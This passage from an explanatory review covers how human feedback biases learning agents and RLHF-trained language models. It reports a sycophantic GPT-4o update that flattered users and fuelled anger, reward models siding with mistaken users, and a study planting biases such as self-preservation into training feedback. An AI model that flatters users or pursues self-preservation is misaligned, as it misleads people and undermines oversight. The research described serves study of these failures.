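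Only the product of the weight and the score matters, so a weight of 1 can have a large or small effect. In Yu and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, the agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 10 for each piece of food. The simulated teacher gave +10 for the action it considered best and −10 for any other. The weight *w* started at 1, so one approving score initially offset the penalty for ten steps. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent received 1 point for each step it kept the pole up. Reward shaping performed much worse there with a teacher's reward of 100 than with 10, even though the simulated teacher made few mistakes.

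### Teachers who accept more than one way

The simulated teacher in Yu and colleagues' study knew one way to win and marked down every other move, including moves that were part of a different winning strategy. This is an extreme case, and people may be more open to other strategies. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) compared a simulated teacher of this kind with 26 volunteers. The program and the volunteers judged the same recorded Pac-Man games, and agents then learned from the game's own reward and, through policy shaping, from each set of judgments.

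The volunteers first judged the games without any instruction about silence. Half were then told to judge strictly, pressing "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. The other half were told to judge leniently, pressing "correct" for reasonably good play and "bad" only for serious mistakes. The table shows the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

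| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knows one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, strict instructions | 447 | 371 |
| People, lenient instructions | 459 | 410 |

People beat the program on both boards, which Cederborg and colleagues had not expected. They tentatively suggest that a person may approve of several good strategies, while the program punished winning moves that differed from its own. The results under strict instructions fit this explanation rather well. People then did only about as well as the program, perhaps because they marked down moves that were good but not the best. If so, some leniency can protect an agent from a teacher's narrow idea of the task.

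The result of this comparison has other possible explanations, however. The instructions also told people how Pac-Man would interpret silence. The program gave no feedback on moves it hadn't met while learning its own policy, so its feedback was incomplete as well as biased toward that policy. Yu and colleagues also found that people did better than a simulated teacher in Pac-Man, and they offer the same explanation, but they had only ten volunteers.

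### Letting the teacher's influence fade

Designers often shrink *w* during training, so that the teacher guides the agent early on and the task reward determines its behavior later. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each of 500 episodes. Yu and colleagues started the weight at 1 and subtracted 1/30,000 after each of 30,000 episodes in Pac-Man. If the partisan teacher's weight also started at 1, it would fall below 0.4 after 46 episodes on Knox and Stone's schedule and after 18,000 on Yu and colleagues'. From then on, route B would be the better choice.

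There is a theoretical reason for fading. Knox and Stone cite a proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that a fixed extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged only if it has the form

$$F(s,s')=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

Here φ is a *potential*, a number attached to each state, and *s′* is the state that follows *s*. Without discounting, the extra rewards along a route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so every route between the same two states earns the same total. To give a total of 3 on either route to the dishwasher, a teacher would have to give 0.5 per step on A and 0.75 per step on B. People are unlikely to do this because, as Cederborg and colleagues point out, the teacher would have to keep track of an enormous amount of information.

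The designer could instead convert the teacher's scores into a potential. Knox and Stone tried this in their 2010 paper, using the highest predicted score in each state as that state's potential. Of the eight combination methods they tested on mountain car, this one influenced learning least. They suspected that people's scores show which action is better in a state but give little information about which states are better. A potential based only on states discards the comparison between actions, so it loses most of the useful advice along with the teacher's preference.

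Fading avoids the need for a potential, but it doesn't make the agent retry a route it has rejected. Suppose the robot tries both routes while *w* is 1 and records a reward of 7 for A and 4 for B. It then greedily takes A and updates its estimate for A each time. As *w* falls, that estimate drops to 5.5 and then to 4.3, but it stays above the 4 recorded for B as long as the teacher has any weight. The robot never goes back to B, which by then would give a reward of nearly 6. Trying B once after *w* had fallen below 0.4 would correct the mistake, so the schedule works only if the robot keeps exploring.

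The agent's starting value estimates matter too. When Knox and Stone started them at 0 on mountain car, where every step gives a reward of −1, the agent soon turned to actions the teacher had not favoured. Nearly all their methods of combining the two rewards did better when the estimates started at about −120, because following good advice then raised them. Low starting values help an agent benefit from its teacher, but they probably make it less likely to discover a route the teacher never suggested.

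*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example with agents that imitate a teacher instead of learning from scores. The student must choose one of four doors. The first opens only with a secret code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good one changes at random between episodes. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. The student can't tell, so it learns to choose among those three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3. When it stops imitating the teacher and starts learning from the task reward, it has to unlearn this habit and then guess the code, which has a one-in-a-million chance per try if the code has six digits.

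Their remedy, ADVISOR, sets the teacher's influence separately for each state. It weights imitation heavily where the student's own observations are enough to predict the teacher's action, and otherwise relies more on the task reward. This would help at the doors, but probably not with a teacher who always lifts the cup first. A robot that can see the cup can predict that choice perfectly, so ADVISOR would still weight imitation heavily.

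### Steering choices without changing the reward

A designer can also keep the teacher's scores out of the robot's value estimates. In *action biasing*, the agent learns *Q* from the task reward alone and adds the teacher's predicted score only when it chooses an action:

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+w\,\hat H(s,a)\right]$$

At the fork between the two routes, the partisan teacher's robot compares 4 + 0.5*w* with 6 − 0.5*w*. It takes A only when *w* exceeds 2, instead of 0.4, because the preference is added only once and doesn't build up over the steps. The generous teacher's robot adds 0.5*w* to both routes, so it always takes B. If the partisan teacher's robot has already followed B to the end, its estimate for that route stays at 6, so it returns to B when *w* falls below 2 without having to rediscover the route by chance.

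Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, recommend action biasing for a different reason, its performance. They compared four combination methods on mountain car and a pole-balancing task. The two best were action biasing and a method that sometimes lets the teacher's model choose the action outright. Reward shaping came last. On the pole task, it made no significant difference to an agent already learning from the task reward, even at the best weight they tried. They didn't test whether any of the methods passed on a teacher's strategy.

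In the same paper, Knox and Stone let people step in while the agent was already learning from the task reward. The weight given to the teacher's feedback rises in situations similar to those where the teacher has recently given feedback, and fades elsewhere. A teacher who keeps returning to the same fork to insist on route A can therefore maintain the preference throughout training. The agent goes back to the task reward, which Knox and Stone treat as the sole definition of good behaviour, only when the teacher stops.

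### No task reward, or no difference between the routes

Without a task reward, an agent's choice depends only on the teacher's feedback. The partisan teacher makes route A worth 3*w* and route B −2*w*, so A has the higher value at every positive weight *w*. The generous teacher makes the routes worth 3*w* and 2*w*, so an agent that adds up its rewards also prefers A, because no step cost offsets the extra praise. A TAMER agent, which compares only the next scores, would take A with the partisan teacher but score the routes equally with the generous one. With either teacher, A's two extra steps count against it only if the teacher penalises them. Knox and Stone (2010) regard TAMER's independence from a task reward as a strength when users want to define the behaviour themselves, and as a weakness when people have already agreed on a reward.

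If both routes have 4 steps, the task reward is present but has no opinion. Each route is worth 6, and the partisan teacher changes this to 6 + 2*w* for A and 6 − 2*w* for B. A greedy robot takes A at any weight above zero, however small. An agent that chooses with probabilities tied to its estimates would recover more gradually. Under the rule that Cederborg and colleagues used for their Q-learning agent, the probability of taking A would be

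$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4w/\tau}}$$

where τ, the *temperature*, sets how random the choices are. At their setting of 1.5, the robot would take A about 93% of the time with *w* at 1, about 57% with *w* at 0.1, and half the time with *w* at 0, provided it kept its estimates for both routes up to date.

The robot arrives just as quickly by either route, so the bias doesn't affect its score. The same is true of the Pac-Man boards, where Q-learning always ended with an optimal policy, but every optimal policy had the same final score. The robot does lose variety. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which human guidance made an agent's skills more focused but less diverse. The loss can go unnoticed for a long time, until a chair blocks route A and the robot has hardly any experience of route B.

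## Evidence that agents take on their teachers' strategies

Ford's main example of a human habit passing into a robot comes from an experiment in which Chao and colleagues' robot learned a left-side condition. In Ford's account, people taught the robot to move objects from the left side of a table to the right. They picked the leftmost object each time, and the robot learned that the task required the leftmost object. The original experiment differed slightly and is weaker evidence of preferential bias than her account suggests.

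### Tea bags on the left side of the table

Chao and colleagues asked five people to teach five tidying tasks to Simon, a humanoid robot. Each person demonstrated each task eight times by moving a single object. An experimenter rearranged the table at random before each task. Nobody scored the robot, which mostly just watched.

The robot compared a snapshot of the table from before each demonstration with one from after it. Whatever had changed about the moved object became part of the goal. The object's features before the move, such as its colour, shape and position, became possible conditions for choosing an object. For each feature, the system worked out the average and the spread over all the demonstrations, and it accepted a new object only if

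$$|x-\mu|<2.5\,\sigma$$

where *x* is the new object's value on that feature, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. The real system applied this test along several directions at once.

In the second task, people had to put green tea bags on the right side of the table. They chose bags that were far to the left, so the robot learned "left side of the table" as a condition of the task. Suppose one teacher's eight bags started an average of 40 cm left of the middle, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot would then accept bags between 15 and 65 cm left of the middle and ignore one only 5 cm left of it, even though that bag needs moving too. If the teacher also demonstrated the task with that bag, the average would become about 36 cm and the standard deviation about 14.5 cm, and the accepted range would extend to the middle of the table.

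Ford's phrase "leftmost object" does not appear in the original, which mentions only bags well on the left side. The task also explains much of the pattern, because bags on the right were already where they belonged and nobody had a reason to pick them up. A teacher's habit can explain only why people passed over bags nearer the middle, if there were any. Chao and colleagues thought that starting far to the left made the goal clearer by contrast, which sounds more like good teaching than a preference for a particular way of tidying.

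Ford also writes that the teachers' habit affected the robot's behaviour. Chao and colleagues instead measured how many demonstrations fitted what the robot had learned. For the tea-bag task, 30 of the 35 usable demonstrations did (85.71%). They treated the left-side condition as an interesting side effect and made use of it, since the robot could apply the same concept in a later task that required moving objects from a shelf to the left side of the table.

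The experiment shows that an agent can turn a regularity in people's demonstrations into a condition that nobody asked for. But because the teachers all chose bags from the same side, it doesn't show an agent taking on one person's strategy. Separating a personal habit from one that the task encourages would require teachers with different habits.

### Learning by playing together

An agent can also learn from a partner instead of watching a demonstration. In one physical maze game, a person and a robot each control the maze's tilt around one axis, so neither can solve it alone. The robot used deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks, and produced results within 30 minutes of play with no earlier training. If each person plays with an untrained agent, researchers can check whether the trained agents reflect the people they learned with.

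A resemblance between the person and the robot would be hard to interpret, though, because any two competent partners facing the same maze will tend to tilt it at similar moments. The relevant comparison is whether people resemble their own agents more than they resemble other people's agents. Influence could also make the two behave differently, because the best partner for someone who tilts the maze sharply may be an agent that tilts it gently.

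Sessions with a real robot take time, so studies tend to have few participants. With seven person-agent pairs, a correlation of 0.8 between some feature of the person's play and the same feature of the agent's would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97. For a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.91, which is compatible with no relationship. With a sample this small, researchers can detect a strong effect but can't estimate its size precisely, and they could conclude almost nothing from a weak result.

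Joint play also mixes several sources of learning. The agent learns from whether the pair succeeds, and its human partner's moves determine which situations it meets. The partner is learning too. Even a convincing correlation would therefore show only that the two had adapted to each other, not that the agent had picked up a strategy from the person's judgments of its play.

### How a slight bias in labels grew

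The clearest measurements of a human bias entering a machine come from a task that involves no agent. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the participants judged 53.08% of all the arrays to be more sad.

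Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on all 5,000 of these answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. The network classified 65.33% of them as more sad. The people's answers had exceeded the correct share by about 3 percentage points and the network's exceeded it by about 15, so the bias had grown roughly fivefold.

To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels. The table shows each set's accuracy and bias, and how the network performed after learning from it. Bias is how many percentage points the share of "more sad" answers is above 50%.

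| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Accuracy of network | Bias of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The same slight lean did almost no damage when the labels were otherwise correct, and took over completely when they were random. A network that learns from random labels can't predict them from the faces, so the best it can do is to give the more common answer every time. It is then right about 53% of the time. If it instead gave each answer as often as the labels did, it would be right with probability

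$$0.53^2+0.47^2\approx 0.502$$

The participants' answers fall between these extremes. When the faces are clear enough, the network's answers match what they show. When people's answers are almost evenly split, a slight lean determines which answer is more common, and the network gives that answer every time.

Something similar could happen to an agent that learns from scores. Suppose a teacher praises a robot for lifting the cup first 53% of the time and for lifting the plate first 47% of the time. Once a TAMER agent had estimated those rates accurately, it would lift the cup first every time. The network's result makes this more plausible, but the network only classified pictures and never took actions or received human feedback on its behavior.

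It also learned from everyone's pooled answers, so opposite leanings would have cancelled out. The experiment therefore shows growth in a bias that many people share, which is closer to general generosity than to one teacher's favourite strategy.

The participants' own bias shrank during the task. They called 56.72% of the arrays more sad in the first quarter and 51.87% after that, so the first quarter contributed more than half of the excess over 50%. A network trained on all the answers also learns from the early ones, which people may have come to see as mistakes. An agent could likewise learn a habit that its teacher has since dropped.

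Glickman and Sharot also tested whether the network influenced people. New participants judged each array, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they called 49.9% of the arrays "more sad". During the sessions with the network, they called 56.3% of the arrays "more sad" in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array. This reached 61.44% in the last block. When the answers came from other people instead, participants did not become more biased.

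If a teacher and the agent they trained play alike after training, the teacher may have picked up the strategy from the agent. Researchers who compare the two therefore need to know how the teacher played before training began.

### Teachers who judged the same Pac-Man games

Evidence on the other side comes from the 26 volunteers whose feedback taught a Pac-Man agent better than the one-policy program did. In their discussion, Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may have done better because they were open to other ways of winning. Their conclusion states this as the reason, although they did not test it directly.

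The experimenters played the games in advance, and every teacher judged the same recorded moves. A teacher's habits therefore couldn't affect which situations the agent learned about, so any difference between the human teachers and the program must have come from their judgments.

The published margins of error look too narrow. On one board, the average score with human teachers was 462, plus or minus 1.08. That margin is calculated as if all 780 training runs were independent, but each teacher's feedback was used in 30 of them. If all the variation came from differences between teachers, the margin would be about 6 points on that board and about 22 on the other, where the published margin is 3.99. The human teachers would still be ahead of the program, which scored 18 points lower on the first board and 41 lower on the second.

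The program's feedback was correct in dangerous positions with only one reasonable move, but it could badly mislead the agent where there were several ways to win. Cederborg and colleagues used a policy-shaping rule that assumed each judgment had a 70% chance of being right. Under that rule, three "bad" marks on a winning move would reduce its estimated probability of being good to about 7%. This is a clear case of narrow feedback slowing an agent down, but an artificial one, since the program copied a single policy exactly and had no information about why that policy worked.

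Cederborg and colleagues compared the agents' scores, so their results don't show whether any of the human teachers passed on a strategy. An agent that clears the left side of the board first can score as well as one that starts on the right. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes before judging anything, and a record of that play could have shown which routes the person liked, but the researchers used the session to familiarise people with the game.

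Another result suggests that the agents could have learned from someone other than their teachers. People stayed silent after about 30% of the moves, and the agents did better when they treated silence as approval. Cederborg and colleagues also compared labeling every recorded move good with labeling every one bad. The all-good labels worked significantly better, which they explain by saying that the recorded moves were better than random ones.

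If a teacher approves of everything, the agent learns nothing from the teacher's judgment and is simply rewarded for repeating the experimenters' moves in the recordings. If the experimenters tended to play in a particular way, the agent could have picked up some of that tendency through feedback from teachers who didn't share it. Using recorded behaviour prevents a teacher's habits from influencing the choice of situations, but allows the habits of whoever made the recordings to influence it instead.

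### Agents that outplayed their trainers

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents can become better players than their teachers, which suggests that they don't simply take on everything about their teachers' play. Like TAMER, Deep TAMER predicts a teacher's scores, but it uses a deep neural network so that the agent can learn from images of the screen. The original TAMER, which has a simpler model, failed to learn a useful policy from the same images.

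Warnell and colleagues had nine people each train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. The trainers first played two full games themselves, to provide a record of their own scores, and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. They then each trained a new agent for 15 minutes. The agent did not learn from the points it won in the game, so it learned how to bowl well only from its trainer's feedback.

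By the end, six of the nine agents had beaten their trainers' average game scores, and the other three had matched them. The agents' average score passed their trainers' after about seven minutes. The agents also did better than an earlier system that had learned the game from human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues think feedback has an advantage when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge.

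That explanation of the scores is convincing, and it shows that an agent need not inherit its teacher's lack of skill. But the agent could still inherit its teacher's strategy. A Bowling player chooses where to release the ball and can make it spin up or down once while it rolls. Suppose a trainer likes to release the ball near the top of the lane and spin it downwards, but often mistimes the spin. An agent that copied this strategy and timed the spin correctly would score higher than its trainer while playing exactly as the trainer prefers.

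A trainer's preferences may also fail to reach the agent. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell before giving feedback, which typically came two to four seconds after the throw or spin it concerned. A trainer who reacts only to the pins rewards any technique that works, so two trainers with very different styles would give the same feedback. That feedback would act much like a task reward and convey little about either trainer's preferences.

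Trainers probably reacted to more than the pins. A session typically contained about 1,000 feedback signals, more than one per second, so some may have been about the player's position before the throw. But people may also have pressed a key several times for the same result. Warnell and colleagues did not compare where trainers and agents released the ball or how they used spin. The score comparison is also rough for individual trainers, because two games are a small sample of a person's bowling.

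### Teaching people how to judge

A more direct way to test whether a habit passes through feedback is to give people the habit and see what the agent learns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) does this for the way people compare two pieces of behaviour. These comparisons are the feedback used here in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In one experiment, some participants learned to compare clips by total reward, and others by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Both groups worked through a detailed example, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of clips from a delivery task. A control group had a session that taught neither rule.

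People who had learned the regret rule gave comparisons that produced reward functions leading to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did. The learning method assumed regret for both groups, so the difference probably came from the people's training. When people had learned the total-reward rule and the method assumed total reward, the results were relatively poor. This result is harder to attribute to the people's training, because both their rule and the method's assumption differed from those in the regret condition.

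The experiment establishes an important link in the argument for preferential bias, because it changed a habit in the teachers and then found a change in what a learner got from their feedback. But that habit was a rule for judging clips, not a strategy for the task. Someone who compares deliveries by regret isn't favouring the northern route over an equally good southern one. A natural extension would be to teach half of the participants to favour one of two equally good routes.

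*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that combines feedback from several trainers of varying reliability and requests feedback mainly on the actions about which the agent is most uncertain. The experiments used simulated feedback, so they don't show whether people's own strategies pass into the agent. The method raises two possibilities worth testing with people.

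Suppose four trainers judge a robot choosing between two equally good routes, and three prefer route A. A method that attributes disagreement to differences in reliability could treat the fourth trainer as unreliable just for preferring route B. The agent would then give that trainer's preference even less weight than a simple average would.

Having agents ask for feedback on their most uncertain choices could also increase the effect of trainers' preferences. When two routes are equally good, an agent has no reason to favour either, so it will tend to be uncertain which to take. It would then ask for feedback most often where only the trainers' preferences can decide the choice. Whether this happens would depend on how the method estimates uncertainty and how strongly trainers prefer one route over the other.

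### What each kind of study isolates

These studies differ in what people gave the learner and in whether the researchers examined the learner's strategy or only its performance.

| What the learner received | Source of the evidence | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Chao and colleagues | The conditions and goals the robot learned |
| Joint play | The two-player maze game | How the person and robot behaved and adapted |
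| Labels for pictures | Glickman and Sharot | How often people and the network answered "more sad" |
| "Correct" and "bad" judgments | Cederborg and colleagues | Game scores during learning |
| Scores for live play | Warnell and colleagues | Game scores of trainers and agents |
| Pairwise comparisons | *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* | The learned reward functions and the behaviour they produced |

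The tea-bag and face experiments each showed that a machine had picked up a specific human tendency, but neither machine learned from feedback on its own behaviour. The Pac-Man and Bowling experiments isolated people's judgments of an agent's actions, but compared only how well the agents played.

Filling this gap with results from demonstration would be risky, because people who give scores can approve of methods they would never use themselves.

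## The two biases in language models trained on human ratings

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT also use human feedback. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier writing. A simpler method, *best-of-N sampling*, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, and only the one with the highest score is kept.

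Researchers in this field rarely use the terms reward bias and preferential bias as Ford does, so applying her terms here requires interpretation. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward bias" for a reward model's reliance on features such as length, which is closer to Ford's preferential bias than to generosity.

### Generosity in comparisons and in single ratings

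General generosity drops out when raters compare answers, as it does with robot clips of equal length. With robots, the undetermined level of the reward could still create a positive cycle. But Lamparth and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action with a single reward, and then the level doesn't affect training either. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

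$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

where π₀ is the model before this training, *r* is the score and β sets how strongly training pursues high scores. Adding *b* to the score of every answer multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so nothing changes. The problem could return if a developer added up rewards over a whole conversation, because a generous offset would then favour longer conversations.

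Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate one answer at a time. A constant bonus added to every rating would still cancel out, but with only two possible ratings, a user who gives a mediocre answer a thumbs-up can't rate an excellent one any higher. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 97% of excellent answers that don't contradict them, 95% of mediocre but pleasant ones, and 80% of excellent answers that do contradict them. Because users are kind to mediocre answers, excellent ones score only 2 percentage points higher, while contradicting the user lowers an excellent answer's score by 17 points. A model trained on these ratings would learn much more about pleasing people than about answering well.

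In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The update had made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning it was too quick to agree with users and flatter them. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that had each seemed beneficial but may have caused the problem together. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

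OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably made the shift worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The pre-release tests shared a weakness with the training signal. A small number of users tried the updated model, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it.

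OpenAI gave no figures for how positive the ratings were and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case is weak evidence of generous rating. It fits preferential bias at least as well, because the explanation depends on users favouring one kind of answer rather than praising everything.

### Tastes for length, layout and agreement

Earlier studies often found that reward models favour long answers, but recent evidence is more mixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models score right and wrong answers to school maths problems. The right answers averaged 171 words in one version and 477 in a padded version. The oldest model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance with the shorter version but usually scored the right answer higher than the wrong one once the right answer was padded. Several newer models did worse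 when the right answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also tested what happened when the user suggested an answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then gave the user's answer the highest score.

| Reward model | User was wrong | User was right |
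|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Even the best model sided with a mistaken user in nearly a quarter of cases. Fein and colleagues corrected for length by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separated long answers from short ones, and removing it. The same approach didn't work well for agreement. Users are often right, and the correction couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

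Other features can also affect the scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. But a feature's effect on a reward model's scores doesn't by itself show that human raters have the same bias.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as lists, jargon or flattery, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority human judgment in 39.4% of cases.

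The models favoured structured answers, such as lists, in 89.5% of the test pairs. In a sample of their training data, raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. This gap is weak evidence that the models amplified the raters' bias, because the two percentages come from different sets of answers, and people judging the test pairs liked structure about as much as the models did. The evidence is stronger for jargon. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data, but the models favoured jargon much more than people did on the test pairs.

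Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the features predicted the models' choices nearly three times as well as people's, with average correlations of +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The negative correlation means that the people who judged the test pairs slightly disliked the features on average, so the models weren't exaggerating those people's taste. The models may have exaggerated patterns in the training data instead. The reward models were slightly less favourable to flattery than people were.

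Some of these tastes may come from AI systems that help to label the data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to judgments by Gemma, a language model following a set of written principles. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still rewarded it. People also don't always prefer longer answers with more formatting. The benchmark in *BiasReducer* (2026) contains 1,000 pairs in which people rejected the answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. Its designers selected pairs that fit this pattern, so the benchmark doesn't show how common the pattern is.

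### How training turns a slight taste into a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a language model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If a share *p* of the original model's answers agree, ideal training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average of *e* to the power β*r* over the answers that agree, *m*₀ is the same average over those that don't, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀, provided the original model sometimes agrees with false beliefs.

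Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and the answers differ in no other way that affects the score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer then scores higher by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that originally agreed 20% of the time would agree about 27% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 5, and 94% with β at 10, even though the raters' preference stays the same. The face classifier also turned a slight bias into a strong one, but without any pressure to score highly.

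Scores usually vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make strong training favour agreement, even if corrections score higher on average. Moderate training could therefore reduce sycophancy while stronger training increases it.

Removing one bias may strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Neither change occurred without the penalty. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without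 causing this kind of harm.

### A bias that no rater holds

A reward model can learn a bias even if its raters don't have it. Raters say which answer is better but not why, and the language model in training usually writes the answers they compare. If its better answers share an irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature too. Similarly, a robot praised for lifting a cup may learn to favor the left side if its teacher always puts the cup there. With a language model, though, the coincidence comes from the learner's own answers rather than from a teacher's habit.

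In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built this coincidence into the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it to give two kinds of answers when a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1, another language model, then replaced human raters. It ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair for training the reward model.

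Only the better answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the worse answer did in 0.12%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs.

Before training with this feedback, the language model mentioned "AI" in 19.4% of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in nearly all of them, whether Hahm and colleagues trained it against the reward model or directly on the comparisons. Best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per prompt raised the share to 60%. It also strengthened nine other biases that the researchers had planted in the same way, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation.

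Much of the large increase in the main experiment probably depended on the planted link between quality and bias. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-N sampling raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. The effect was also much smaller in two models without the planted link. When these were trained against reward models fitted to the same biased comparisons, the share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The biased comparisons alone can therefore pass on the bias.

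To check that people would make similar choices to GPT-4.1, Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 participants online, who each chose the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. The researchers excluded seven results in which a participant had chosen the same answer as both best and worst. In 36.05% of the remaining 993, the best answer mentioned "AI" and the worst did not, while the reverse was true in 1.31%. People and GPT-4.1 agreed on the best answer 54.16% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

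These results support using GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for human raters, but they aren't a demanding test of those raters. The researchers designed the answers without "AI" to be unhelpful or harmful, so people had good reason to reject them. Each prompt also had only one human rater, and the main training runs used GPT-4.1's rankings. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such a strong link between quality and bias arises in ordinary training.

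### What raters believe about the learner

Raters' choices can also depend on how capable they think the learner is. For example, a rater may choose a fast route beside a cliff for an expert driver but a slow inland route for a beginner. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues argue that raters judge an action by what they expect this learner to do next, not by what a perfect learner would do.

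They also calculate how much a mistaken belief can cost. Let *J*\* be the return of the best policy that any set of choices between the given pairs could produce, and let δ be the rater's error in estimating the value of one action. The trained agent's return *J* then satisfies

$$J\ge J^*-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the agent loses at most 5. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without noise and that the agent learns each state separately, so it doesn't apply directly to language models. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several errors by using the largest δ. That bound seems too low if two errors occur in the same state, because a rater could underrate the best action and overrate a worse one, and the errors would add up.

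One test of the idea used a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent moved at random at different rates. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 if the simulated rater knew that, and 3.47 if the rater assumed it did so half the time. Accurate beliefs usually led to the best score, but not always. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 3.11 with a rater who assumed it never did, and 1.47 with a rater who knew the true rate.

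The experiment with people used a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one along the same route. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis included 46 from each group.

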